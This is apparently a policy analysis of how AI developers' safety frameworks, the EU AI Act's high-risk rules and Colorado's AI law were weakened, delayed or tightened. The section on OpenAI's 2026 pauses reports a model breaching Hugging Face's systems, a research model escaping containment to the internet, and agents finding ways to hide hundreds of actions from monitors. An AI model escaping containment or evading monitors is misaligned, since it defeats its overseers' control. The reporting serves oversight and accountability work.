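Suppose a rival's model can help novices make a biological weapon and its filters stop 60% of harmful requests, while OpenAI's filters stop 99%. The clause would let OpenAI accept filters that stop 70%, provided it concluded that attackers would use the rival's model anyway. Because of the fourth condition, OpenAI could not become the least careful developer in that area. Anthropic's clause of October 2024 had no such minimum. But OpenAI's minimum depends on the rival's safeguards, so if several developers adopted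 the same rule, they could all end up just above the rival's level. Stelling and colleagues warn that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could weaken collectively.

In the framework's change log, OpenAI described the provision as clarifying its "focus on marginal risk". It was plainer in its announcement of the revision, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI named no rival that had done so, so the clause rested on what might happen rather than on a measured change in risk.

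OpenAI is not known to have invoked the clause, and any use should be easy to notice because OpenAI has promised to announce it. However, rivals' models can also influence its decisions less visibly. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from models that other developers have already released. If a rival's model makes borderline safeguards look adequate, OpenAI has not formally lowered its requirements, and the framework does not oblige it to announce anything.

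### What OpenAI dropped in 2025

The 2025 revision also removed or downgraded several parts of the first version.

| Part of the first version | What OpenAI did | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" and "medium" risk levels | Removed them | They had played no operational role |
| Persuasion | Moved it to usage rules, such as a ban on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse | It does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and many of its problems need solutions across society |
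| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Made them a subject of research | Proper study requires classified information, and builders face physical barriers such as access to fissile material |
| Model autonomy | Kept self-improvement as a tracked risk; made long-range autonomy and self-replication subjects of research | Self-improvement is a distinct danger, while OpenAI's account of how the others cause harm is not yet mature |
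| Safety drills | Gave them lower priority | Continuous attempts to defeat the safeguards are a more durable approach |

OpenAI promised to study the risks it moved to research and develop tests for them, but it set no High or Critical threshold for them. It now tracks a risk fully only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Manipulation that slowly damaged a country's elections would seem to fail the last requirement, even if the eventual harm were large.

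Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A LessWrong commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argued that it could not cope with a model at the Critical level of the framework's first version. Even the High level had meant, roughly, a model able to bring about change across a whole country. The commentary added that a preparedness framework exists to track such dangers long before they become problems.

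OpenAI's reasons did not include a finding that any of these dangers had decreased. Fissile material was already as hard to obtain in 2023 as it was in 2025. Removing levels that had no consequences does little harm, but removing a category ends the regular testing that might have shown the danger growing. OpenAI later brought back limited coverage of harmful manipulation in the 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

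Economic reasons are easier to see in the changes to testing. OpenAI said it emphasises automated tests because it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. This saves time, though automated tests run on every model may also catch problems that occasional expert studies miss.

Another forum commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the revised framework more sensibly structured and much better on the risk that a model with harmful goals causes damage inside the company. But it objected that the new text generally does not specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, which left the text "[not] much of a commitment".

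### The pauses of 2026

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the text again before any of its models reached the Critical level. In July 2026, one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in another upcoming model, Astra. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, still applying the April 2025 version of the framework. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

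OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that gave tools to its more capable models. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

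OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work, and wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

In August the company stopped many Astra workloads but continued others that met its strictest new requirements. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until adequate safeguards are in place. Whether OpenAI complied depends on two questions it decided itself: whether the rule covers a model that only might be Critical, and whether the August requirements counted as adequate safeguards.

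A second pause followed within weeks. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, OpenAI disclosed in October that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because an internal research model had briefly gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes the escape to a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and dates it to 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV dates the escape to 2 September, but the later date fits the length of the pause.

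OpenAI used those days to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these before it restarted, and cut its frontier training off from the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an outside pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had also found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

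The case that evidence drove this tightening is much stronger than it is for the relaxations of 2025. OpenAI had just learned that its models could escape, and the measures addressed the specific ways they had done so. It also did not wait for its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had recently concluded that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Both companies were preparing to go public. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to keep working on safety independently while supporting shared standards.

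Economic motives may still have played a part. A company whose model has broken into another firm's systems risks lawsuits and lost customers if it happens again. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for Astra was so high. A training pause costs somewhat less than usual during such a shortage, since it can free chips for paying customers. The same article reports that Altman had told staff at a meeting about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers, which suggests that OpenAI did not want to bear the cost of a longer pause alone.

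In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. It appears not to have released a new version by early December, so the competitor clause is still in force. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI described further measures, including safety cases, a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and a decision to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI has announced these stricter rules only in blog posts, and until it adds them to the framework, it can weaken them without an entry in the change log.

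### Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn partly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. The researchers also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and warned that outsiders cannot easily tell reasonable adaptation from weakening when a developer publishes no record of its changes.

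Google DeepMind's removal of the "2x" figure from its AI research threshold is one of these cases. Zhu reproduces the full wording, which contains a second change. The old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, and the new one covers a model that "has been used" to do so. Google DeepMind could have applied its safeguards under the old wording to a model able to speed up research before anyone used it for that purpose, but the new wording requires the acceleration to have already happened.

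In announcing the revision, Google DeepMind described its capability thresholds as "sharpened". The revision allowed the company to consider marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding on a release, and replaced three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function". By contrast, the next revision, version 3.1, strengthened ten commitments and weakened six.

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, published five versions between February 2025 and June 2026 and never explained what had changed. Across the four revisions it weakened or removed 43 commitments, strengthened 23 and added 22. In August 2025 it replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In June 2026 it dropped a numerical limit on dishonesty, which had required its models to lie less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK, in favour of a general statement about acceptable risk.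 A limit that allowed so much lying was hardly strict, but outsiders could check it.

Meta announced its most important relaxation. Its old framework prohibited releasing a model that reached the high-risk threshold. The new one permits release if Meta has strong additional evidence that its safeguards withstand attack and reduce the risk to a moderate level. Meta recorded this in its change log as replacing "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". It also added 57 commitments in that revision, far more than any other developer.

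Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but since February 2026 it has promised to do so at least every twelve months. It said it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The European code of practice requires an assessment at least once a year, so Microsoft seems to have reduced a voluntary commitment to the legal minimum, and competition may have played no part in the change.

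### Measuring unannounced changes

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, counted weakened commitments and also measured how many changes developers had disclosed. A "silent revision" is a material change to a published commitment that the developer's account of the revision does not identify. Zhu collected 43 framework versions and nine related documents from twelve developers, together with every change log, announcement and marked-up text. Nine of the 43 files replaced earlier ones without a new version number, and two of those replacements made material changes to the framework.

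Zhu analyzed individual commitments, defined as any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly. For twelve pairs of consecutive versions, Zhu looked for each commitment's counterpart in the later text and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it. Zhu grouped new commitments separately. This produced 710 entries.

Each material change was then classified by what a reader could learn from the developer's account alone. A change is "announced" if the account states both the change and its direction. It is "partially announced" if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but does not explain how it changed. For example, Microsoft mentioned "adjusting" its schedule but did not say that the reviews became less frequent. A change is "silent" if the account does not mention it even in general terms.

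The study reports two rates:

- strict rate = (partially announced + silent) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's 2025 revision contained 42 material changes, of which 18 were announced, 14 partially announced and 10 silent. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, is (14 + 10) ÷ 42 = 0.57. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 10 ÷ 42 = 0.24. The competitor clause counts as announced. OpenAI's twelve-item change log omits a change to outside scrutiny. The company had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the new version provides for outside evaluation only when OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible. The log also omits a new footnote under which models derived from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

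| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
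| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Across the eight revisions that came with an account, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. Developers mentioned the general subject of about a third of the changes but left readers to find the changes themselves. Longer explanations hardly helped. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but fully identified only 28 of 86 changes. Rates tended to be lower when developers listed more separate items, although eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

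Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Excluding these mixed cases lowers the share of weakenings only from 75% to 70%. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers were therefore about as likely to mention the subject of a weakening as that of a strengthening, but they were less likely to make the direction of the change clear when it was a weakening.

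Zhu considers two explanations from research on organisations. One is that people who write a change log record the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest. This would explain gaps in the log, but not why weakenings are harder to find. The other is that organisations display their formal rules to outsiders and are quieter about loosening them. This better explains the difference. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, because staff may just be more enthusiastic about new measures.

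The coding is the study's main weakness. A Claude model made the first pass through all 710 entries. Zhu then checked 244 individually and accepted the other 466 after sampling 45 of them. Additional Claude models repeated the coding, and Zhu re-examined the 249 entries where their answers differed from the earlier answers. Zhu was the only human coder, and all the models came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study.

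The models agreed closely on which changes were material and in which direction they went. They agreed less on whether a change was announced, and in a test on 50 entries, agreement for two of them fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. As Zhu corrected the coding, the lenient rate dropped from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. The finding that most changes weakened commitments is therefore more secure than any exact figure for how many went unannounced. The study also does not compare AI developers with other industries, so it cannot show whether they disclose their revisions unusually badly.

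### Why weaker commitments do not prove competitive pressure

A count of weakened commitments gives the same weight to a reporting deadline as to a promise not to release a dangerous model. It also includes changes that had good reasons. Developers wrote the first frameworks before they had much experience testing for catastrophic risks, and some early promises probably proved impractical or useless. OpenAI's footnote on derived models relaxes the requirements, but if a model fell short of the High threshold, a smaller copy of it usually will too.

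The law can produce the same pattern without any pressure from rivals. Developers can be fined under California's SB 53 for violating a published framework, which gives their lawyers a reason to replace precise promises with vague ones. But there is little evidence in the figures that this is the main cause, since the share of weakenings in revisions was 78% before the law took effect and 72% afterwards.

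Developers facing the same competition also revised their commitments quite differently. Of the existing commitments that each materially changed, OpenAI weakened 30 of 32 and Meta weakened 11 of 24. Competition may have affected OpenAI more, since its models were closer to the thresholds, but OpenAI may also have started with promises that were harder to keep. Zhu's data cannot separate these explanations, because the study did not compare the timing of revisions with rivals' releases or with the cost of each commitment. Competitor clauses are more direct evidence, because in them developers state that a rival's conduct can be a reason to do less, even if they have never acted on it.

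### Legal duties to explain a revision

California and the European Union both regulate how developers revise their frameworks. Zhu argues that their rules require developers to explain a revision but not to identify each change.

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Zhu's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | After a material modification | At every update, with an assessment at least every twelve months | Whenever a developer revises a commitment materially |
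| What the developer must provide | The new framework and a justification | The new framework and a change log stating how and why it changed | A list of every material change and its direction, which readers can check against the text |
| Recipient and deadline | The public, within 30 days | The EU's AI Office, within five business days | Added to the existing publication duties |

Outside access to OpenAI's models illustrates the difference. In a justification, OpenAI might explain that it had adopted a more flexible approach to external testing. In an entry under Zhu's proposal, it would have to quote both the old promise of research and government access and the discretionary provision that replaced it, and label the change a weakening. Regulators and journalists could then ask OpenAI about that decision.

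SB 53 does not seem to have made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions with an account before January 2026 and 67% for the five after, but eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect. xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision, although the duty to publish a justification had begun six months earlier. Whether xAI broke the law depends partly on what counts as a "material modification", which the statute does not define.

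A marked-up copy of the old text would automatically satisfy Zhu's proposal. Anthropic publishes one for most of its revisions, though it did not for version 3.0. Such a copy shows every edit but does not identify the important ones, so a developer could hide a serious relaxation among dozens of wording corrections. When Zhu traced one of Anthropic's marked-up revisions, all five material changes were visible, but for two of them Anthropic had published nothing that showed whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker.

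Developers can also keep their legal framework separate from their voluntary one. OpenAI's framework under SB 53 is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which contains neither the competitor clause nor the rule to halt development at the Critical level. Both are in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI could apparently rewrite either provision without triggering the legal duty to justify the change, as long as its legal framework stayed the same.

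Anthropic also has a separate compliance document, with an itemised change log covering four versions. It has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them, so the public cannot check the log against the texts. But the EU's AI Office receives each update to the frameworks that developers submit under the code, so it can compare the versions without waiting for a new law.

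## The European Union's delay of its rules for high-risk AI

In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation took effect six days before the first of those rules were due to apply. The main official reason, that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, was true. But the regulation also loosened several duties that did not depend on those standards, and the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had presented the package as a way to make European companies more competitive. Nobody justified the delay with a finding that the systems had become less dangerous.

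### What the AI Act required and when

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its first bans on harmful practices began in February 2025. Its duties for general-purpose models, detailed in the EU's Code of Practice, also began before the delay, and the new regulation did not postpone them.

The high-risk rules cover two groups of AI systems. The first is stand-alone systems used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams, policing or border control. The second is AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The rules were due to apply to the first group from 2 August 2026 and to the second a year later.

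A company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, document how the system works, make human oversight possible, and ensure it is accurate and hard to attack. The company must also run a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the requirements, before selling the system. But the Act does not specify, for instance, which tests for bias the supplier of a recruitment tool should run on its data or what results are good enough.

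Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail. The Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and their joint committee, JTC 21, prepares the drafts. National members comment on each draft in a stage called the Enquiry and normally approve the finished text in a Formal Vote. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks the standard against the Act and, if the two match, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the corresponding legal duties. Companies can comply in other ways, but they then have to show that their approach is sufficient.

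The committee could not finish the standards in time. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, listed several causes: the standards were complex, the standards bodies had limited resources, and some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in international standards. The committee also had to reach consensus among an unusually large and diverse membership. Smith described heated disputes among members over working methods and participation.

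In October 2025 the standards bodies relaxed their own procedure to speed up delayed standards, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional and temporary measure". If the Enquiry on a draft had a positive outcome, they would skip the Formal Vote and leave any comments for the next version. They also planned a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

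Even with the shortcut, CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard only on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). That was three weeks before the original deadline, and the Commission still had to review it. Member states were also late to name the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would assess conformity.

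### How the delay became law

Industry asked for changes months before the Commission proposed any. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) recounts that the trade association had led calls to simplify the Act since early 2025 and published detailed recommendations that June. In October, EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), a position paper on the needs of European AI start-ups and smaller firms, argued that the standards were unlikely to be fully available in time and called for simpler rules to make European AI companies more competitive. Nine days later, the leaders of the EU's member states asked the Commission for further simplification, including of digital rules.

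The Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. Maria Niestadt's briefing for the European Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), traces what happened next. National governments agreed their position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted theirs five days later by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Negotiators failed to reach a deal in April, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, but reached one on 7 May after nine hours of talks. Parliament approved the text on 16 June, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July.

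The approaching deadline made it harder to reject individual parts of the package. Without an agreement by August, the original date would have stood whether or not the standards existed, so anyone who thought a delay was unavoidable had a reason to accept the other amendments that came with it. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE also complained about the time pressure, but for a different reason. It wanted the delay settled first so that legislators could use the extra time to examine whether the Act worked and change it where needed before the rules applied.

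### Which duties changed

An amending regulation must set out every change, so readers do not face the problem that Zhu found in AI developers' change logs. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks each addition and deletion in the text of the Act. The main changes were as follows.

| Duty | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems | Start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 | Postponed by 16 months |
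| Requirements for high-risk AI in products | Start moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 | Postponed by 12 months |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 | Postponed by 4 months for older systems |
| AI literacy | Companies must support their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level | Narrowed |
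| Definition of a safety component | Excludes functions such as convenience and efficiency, unless their failure would endanger people | Narrowed |
| AI in machinery | Most of the Act no longer applies directly; the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028 | Moved |
| Registration of systems that a company judges not to be high-risk despite their sensitive use | Companies submit fewer details | Narrowed |
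| Documentation and fines | Companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines | Narrowed |
| Supervision by the EU's AI Office | Clearer powers to inspect and fine companies whose AI systems run on their own general-purpose models | Strengthened |

The new definition of a safety component affects which products the rules cover. Software that assigns lifts to floors to shorten waiting times would normally fall outside the definition, while software that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger would still be covered.

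Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement for stand-alone systems the most consequential change. The postponement does more than delay compliance, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules begin to apply. Under the old timetable, a company that first sold a recruitment tool in January 2027 would have had to meet all the requirements. Under the new one, it can keep selling the tool after December 2027 without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A private company with a stable product could therefore remain exempt permanently. Many AI systems change often enough that they may lose the exemption quickly, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

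### Missing standards and competitiveness

The Commission gave both explanations from the start. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) opened with a programme to strengthen competitiveness and reduce regulatory burden. It then cited missing standards and delays in setting up authorities, which the Commission expected to raise compliance costs and slow innovation. Two days later, *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a set of Commission slides for national officials, described simplification as "a support tool to EU competitiveness". The recitals of the final regulation, which set out its reasons, emphasise the standards much more. According to recital 40, applying the rules in August 2026 without standards or authorities risked raising costs so much that the date was no longer justified.

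The lack of standards is a good explanation for the delay itself. Smith and others had documented the problem, and the postponed duties were the ones companies needed the standards for. If the standards bodies had finished in 2025, the case for moving the date would have been much weaker.

That explanation does not work for the rest of the package. The duty to ensure AI literacy had applied since February 2025 and did not depend on harmonised standards. Yet Niestadt reports that changing it accounted for more than half of the Commission's estimated savings, €222.75 million out of up to €429.5 million a year. The new timetable would save companies between €68 million and €204 million. These estimates are for the original proposal, which would have removed the literacy duty from companies altogether. The final text only weakens the duty, so that change probably saves less. Still, the estimates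 indicate that the Commission wanted cost cuts that went well beyond dealing with the missing standards.

The EU was also simplifying rules in other industries. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* lists ten simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects including farming, chemicals, defence and cars. The EU would probably have tried to simplify the AI Act even if the Act's standards had been ready on time.

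Much of the reasoning behind this programme comes from Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. As Niestadt summarises it, accumulated regulation raises compliance costs, keeps new companies out of markets and can put EU companies at a disadvantage to those in other blocs. This reasoning supports reducing burdens in general but does not explain why the high-risk rules should start 16 months later.

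The argument is also less straightforward for the AI Act than for a tax or labour law that applies only to European producers. An American company selling a recruitment tool in the EU must follow the Act too, so a delay helps both it and its European rivals. European companies gain an advantage only if the rules cost them proportionally more, perhaps because they are smaller or sell less outside the EU. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates overly simplistic and warns that looser rules could entrench foreign companies in markets they already dominate.

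American companies supported the delay. AmCham EU, which speaks for American business in Europe, welcomed the adjusted timetable in *Digital Omnibus* (2025), published the day after the proposal. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, considered a delay necessary. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported that critics saw the deal as Europe caving in to Big Tech.

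There is less evidence that the US government influenced the decision. None of the regulation's 47 recitals mentions the United States, although legislators would be unlikely to cite foreign pressure in a law even if it had mattered. The omission is still some evidence against US influence, because the EU has openly said it delayed bank rules to match other countries. European telecoms companies and small businesses also wanted more time, so the delay can be explained without American pressure.

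Under both explanations, the delay was a revision made mainly for economic reasons. Since 2024, legislators had learned chiefly that compliance would be harder and more expensive than expected. The Commission also acknowledged that several of its original cost estimates for the Act might have been too low. The missing standards raised a separate concern about whether the rules would work, since authorities in different countries might have interpreted the rules differently. That concern justifies a delay only until the standards are ready.

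### A delay tied to the standards or fixed dates

The European Commission had proposed a delay of that kind. The rules would apply to stand-alone systems six months, and to products twelve months, after the Commission confirmed that standards or suitable substitutes, such as official guidelines, were available. If it did not confirm this in time, the rules would apply anyway from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products. Parliament and the Council removed the link to the standards and made these deadlines the starting dates.

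The final regulation delays the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months, to December 2027, even if the standards are ready earlier. Under the Commission's proposal, if it had found in January 2027 that the standards were ready, the rules would have started in July 2027. If the standards were still not ready by December 2027, the rules would start on the same day under both versions. The fixed dates can therefore make the delay longer than it would have been under the Commission's proposal, but never shorter.

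There are practical arguments for accepting a fixed date. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* points out that the Commission's mechanism would have left businesses unsure when the rules would apply. Six months' notice is short for a company that has to redesign a product and have it assessed. A fixed date also avoids arguments about whether an incomplete set of standards counts as ready. Linking the date to the standards' readiness would have given companies with experts on the standards committees a reason to slow the work down.

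Industry groups disagreed about when the rules should start. Niestadt reports that CCIA Europe asked for the two fixed dates that became law. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the start tied to the standards and official guidance. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted a full year after the standards were in place. The Commission had already proposed both dates as final deadlines, so their match with CCIA Europe's request does not show that its lobbying decided the matter.

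The change weakens the Commission's case for not doing an impact assessment, the study of costs and benefits that normally accompanies a major proposal. The Commission had argued that the amendments were technical and left no policy options it could meaningfully compare. Parliament and the Council then compared two ways of setting the date and chose the one the Commission had not proposed.

### Objections and replies

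Shortly before the proposal appeared, civil society groups and trade unions called on the Commission to stop any attempt to reopen the AI Act and other digital rights laws. In the consultation, several business representatives had asked for the high-risk rules to start later, while non-governmental organisations and citizens disputed the need for a delay. Small and medium-sized companies, which the Commission expected to benefit especially, mostly asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

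Critics objected to both the delay and the other amendments. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued that the proposals went far beyond targeted changes. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, called the package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". The two European data protection bodies supported the general aim of easing the Act's introduction but opposed the end of registration and the changes to AI literacy.

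Under the Act, a company can decide that a system used in a sensitive area is not high-risk if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register these systems in a public database, arguing that companies should not bear that burden for systems without a significant risk. Companies would still have had to document their reasoning and show it to authorities on request. But without registration, neither the authorities nor the public would easily learn that a company had exempted its system.

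The Commission replied that it was making the Act easier to apply without lowering protection. An official said that "simplification is not deregulation", according to To Vima's *EU delays high-risk AI rules to 2027 after tech pushback*. The Commission also argued that its amendments would not affect fundamental rights because they left the range of regulated systems and the main requirements unchanged.

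This is a fair description of the requirements that were only postponed, since their content stayed largely the same, but it leaves out the people who encounter these systems in the meantime. A qualified applicant whom a faulty recruitment tool rejects in early 2027 gains nothing from rules that start that December. The Commission estimated how much companies would save from the delay, but not how it would harm the people the rules were meant to protect. The final regulation also went further than the proposal in one respect, by adopting a new definition of a safety component that changes which systems count as high-risk.

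Parliament and the Council accepted several of the objections. They kept registration in a simpler form. The Commission had proposed shifting responsibility for AI literacy from companies to itself and national governments, but Parliament and the Council kept a weaker duty on companies. They also restored a strict necessity test for using sensitive personal data, such as information about health or ethnicity, to detect bias. They did not shorten the maximum delay.

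### The ban on "nudification" apps

The same regulation added a ban that the Commission had not proposed. The ban covers AI systems that create or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Apps that undress people in photographs are the best-known example.

The ban covers apps sold for this purpose, but a company also breaks the law if it supplies a general image generator that can predictably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards against this. Safeguards might include removing harmful images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output or responding to reports of abuse. People and organisations that use a system professionally break the law only if they use it to produce the banned material.

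The ban followed a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). National governments added it to their negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and the parliamentary committees backed a similar ban five days later. It has applied since 2 December, less than nine months after the governments first agreed on it. Legislators could move this quickly partly because they attached the ban to a bill they already had to pass before August.

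The ban counts as evidence-driven, though the evidence was not especially systematic. Legislators responded to "technological and societal developments" since the Act's adoption, above all the widespread use of systems that produce these images. They cited no study or estimate of how many people had been harmed, and public anger about one company's product probably influenced the timing. But they were reacting to harm that had already happened, and they made the law stricter despite the costs to developers.

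The ban also shows that legislators were willing to impose a safety duty without a harmonised standard. Developers have to judge which safeguards are reasonable by comparing them with the state of the art, and they had only about four months to prepare after the regulation entered into force. Developers of image generators faced some of the same uncertainty that had justified 16 more months for suppliers of recruitment software, although a ban on one type of output is much simpler to apply than the high-risk rules, which cover uses from exam marking to medical devices and require a formal assessment.

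## Colorado's AI law, delayed and then replaced

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It covered much of the same software as the EU's high-risk rules, such as tools that rank job applicants. The legislature postponed the law in August 2025, before any of its requirements took effect. In May 2026 it replaced the law with a narrower one that no longer requires companies to check whether their software discriminates. Lawmakers made the change mainly because of what the law would cost and because other states had no comparable rules. They had also learned that state agencies could not agree on what the law covered.

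### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) placed duties on developers, who make AI systems, and on deployers, the organisations that use them. It covered AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident, meaning one that affects education, jobs, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

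Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which means unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, age or disability. The law applied whether or not anyone intended to discriminate (The Colorado Sun, 2024). If a company carried out the law's more specific duties, courts would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the state's Attorney General showed otherwise.

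Developers had to tell deployers what kind of data they had trained the system on, what its limits were and how they had tested it for discrimination. Deployers had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment of each system at least once a year. The programme had to be reasonable in light of a recognised framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO 42001. Both frameworks already existed, so Colorado did not have to wait for new technical standards as the EU did.

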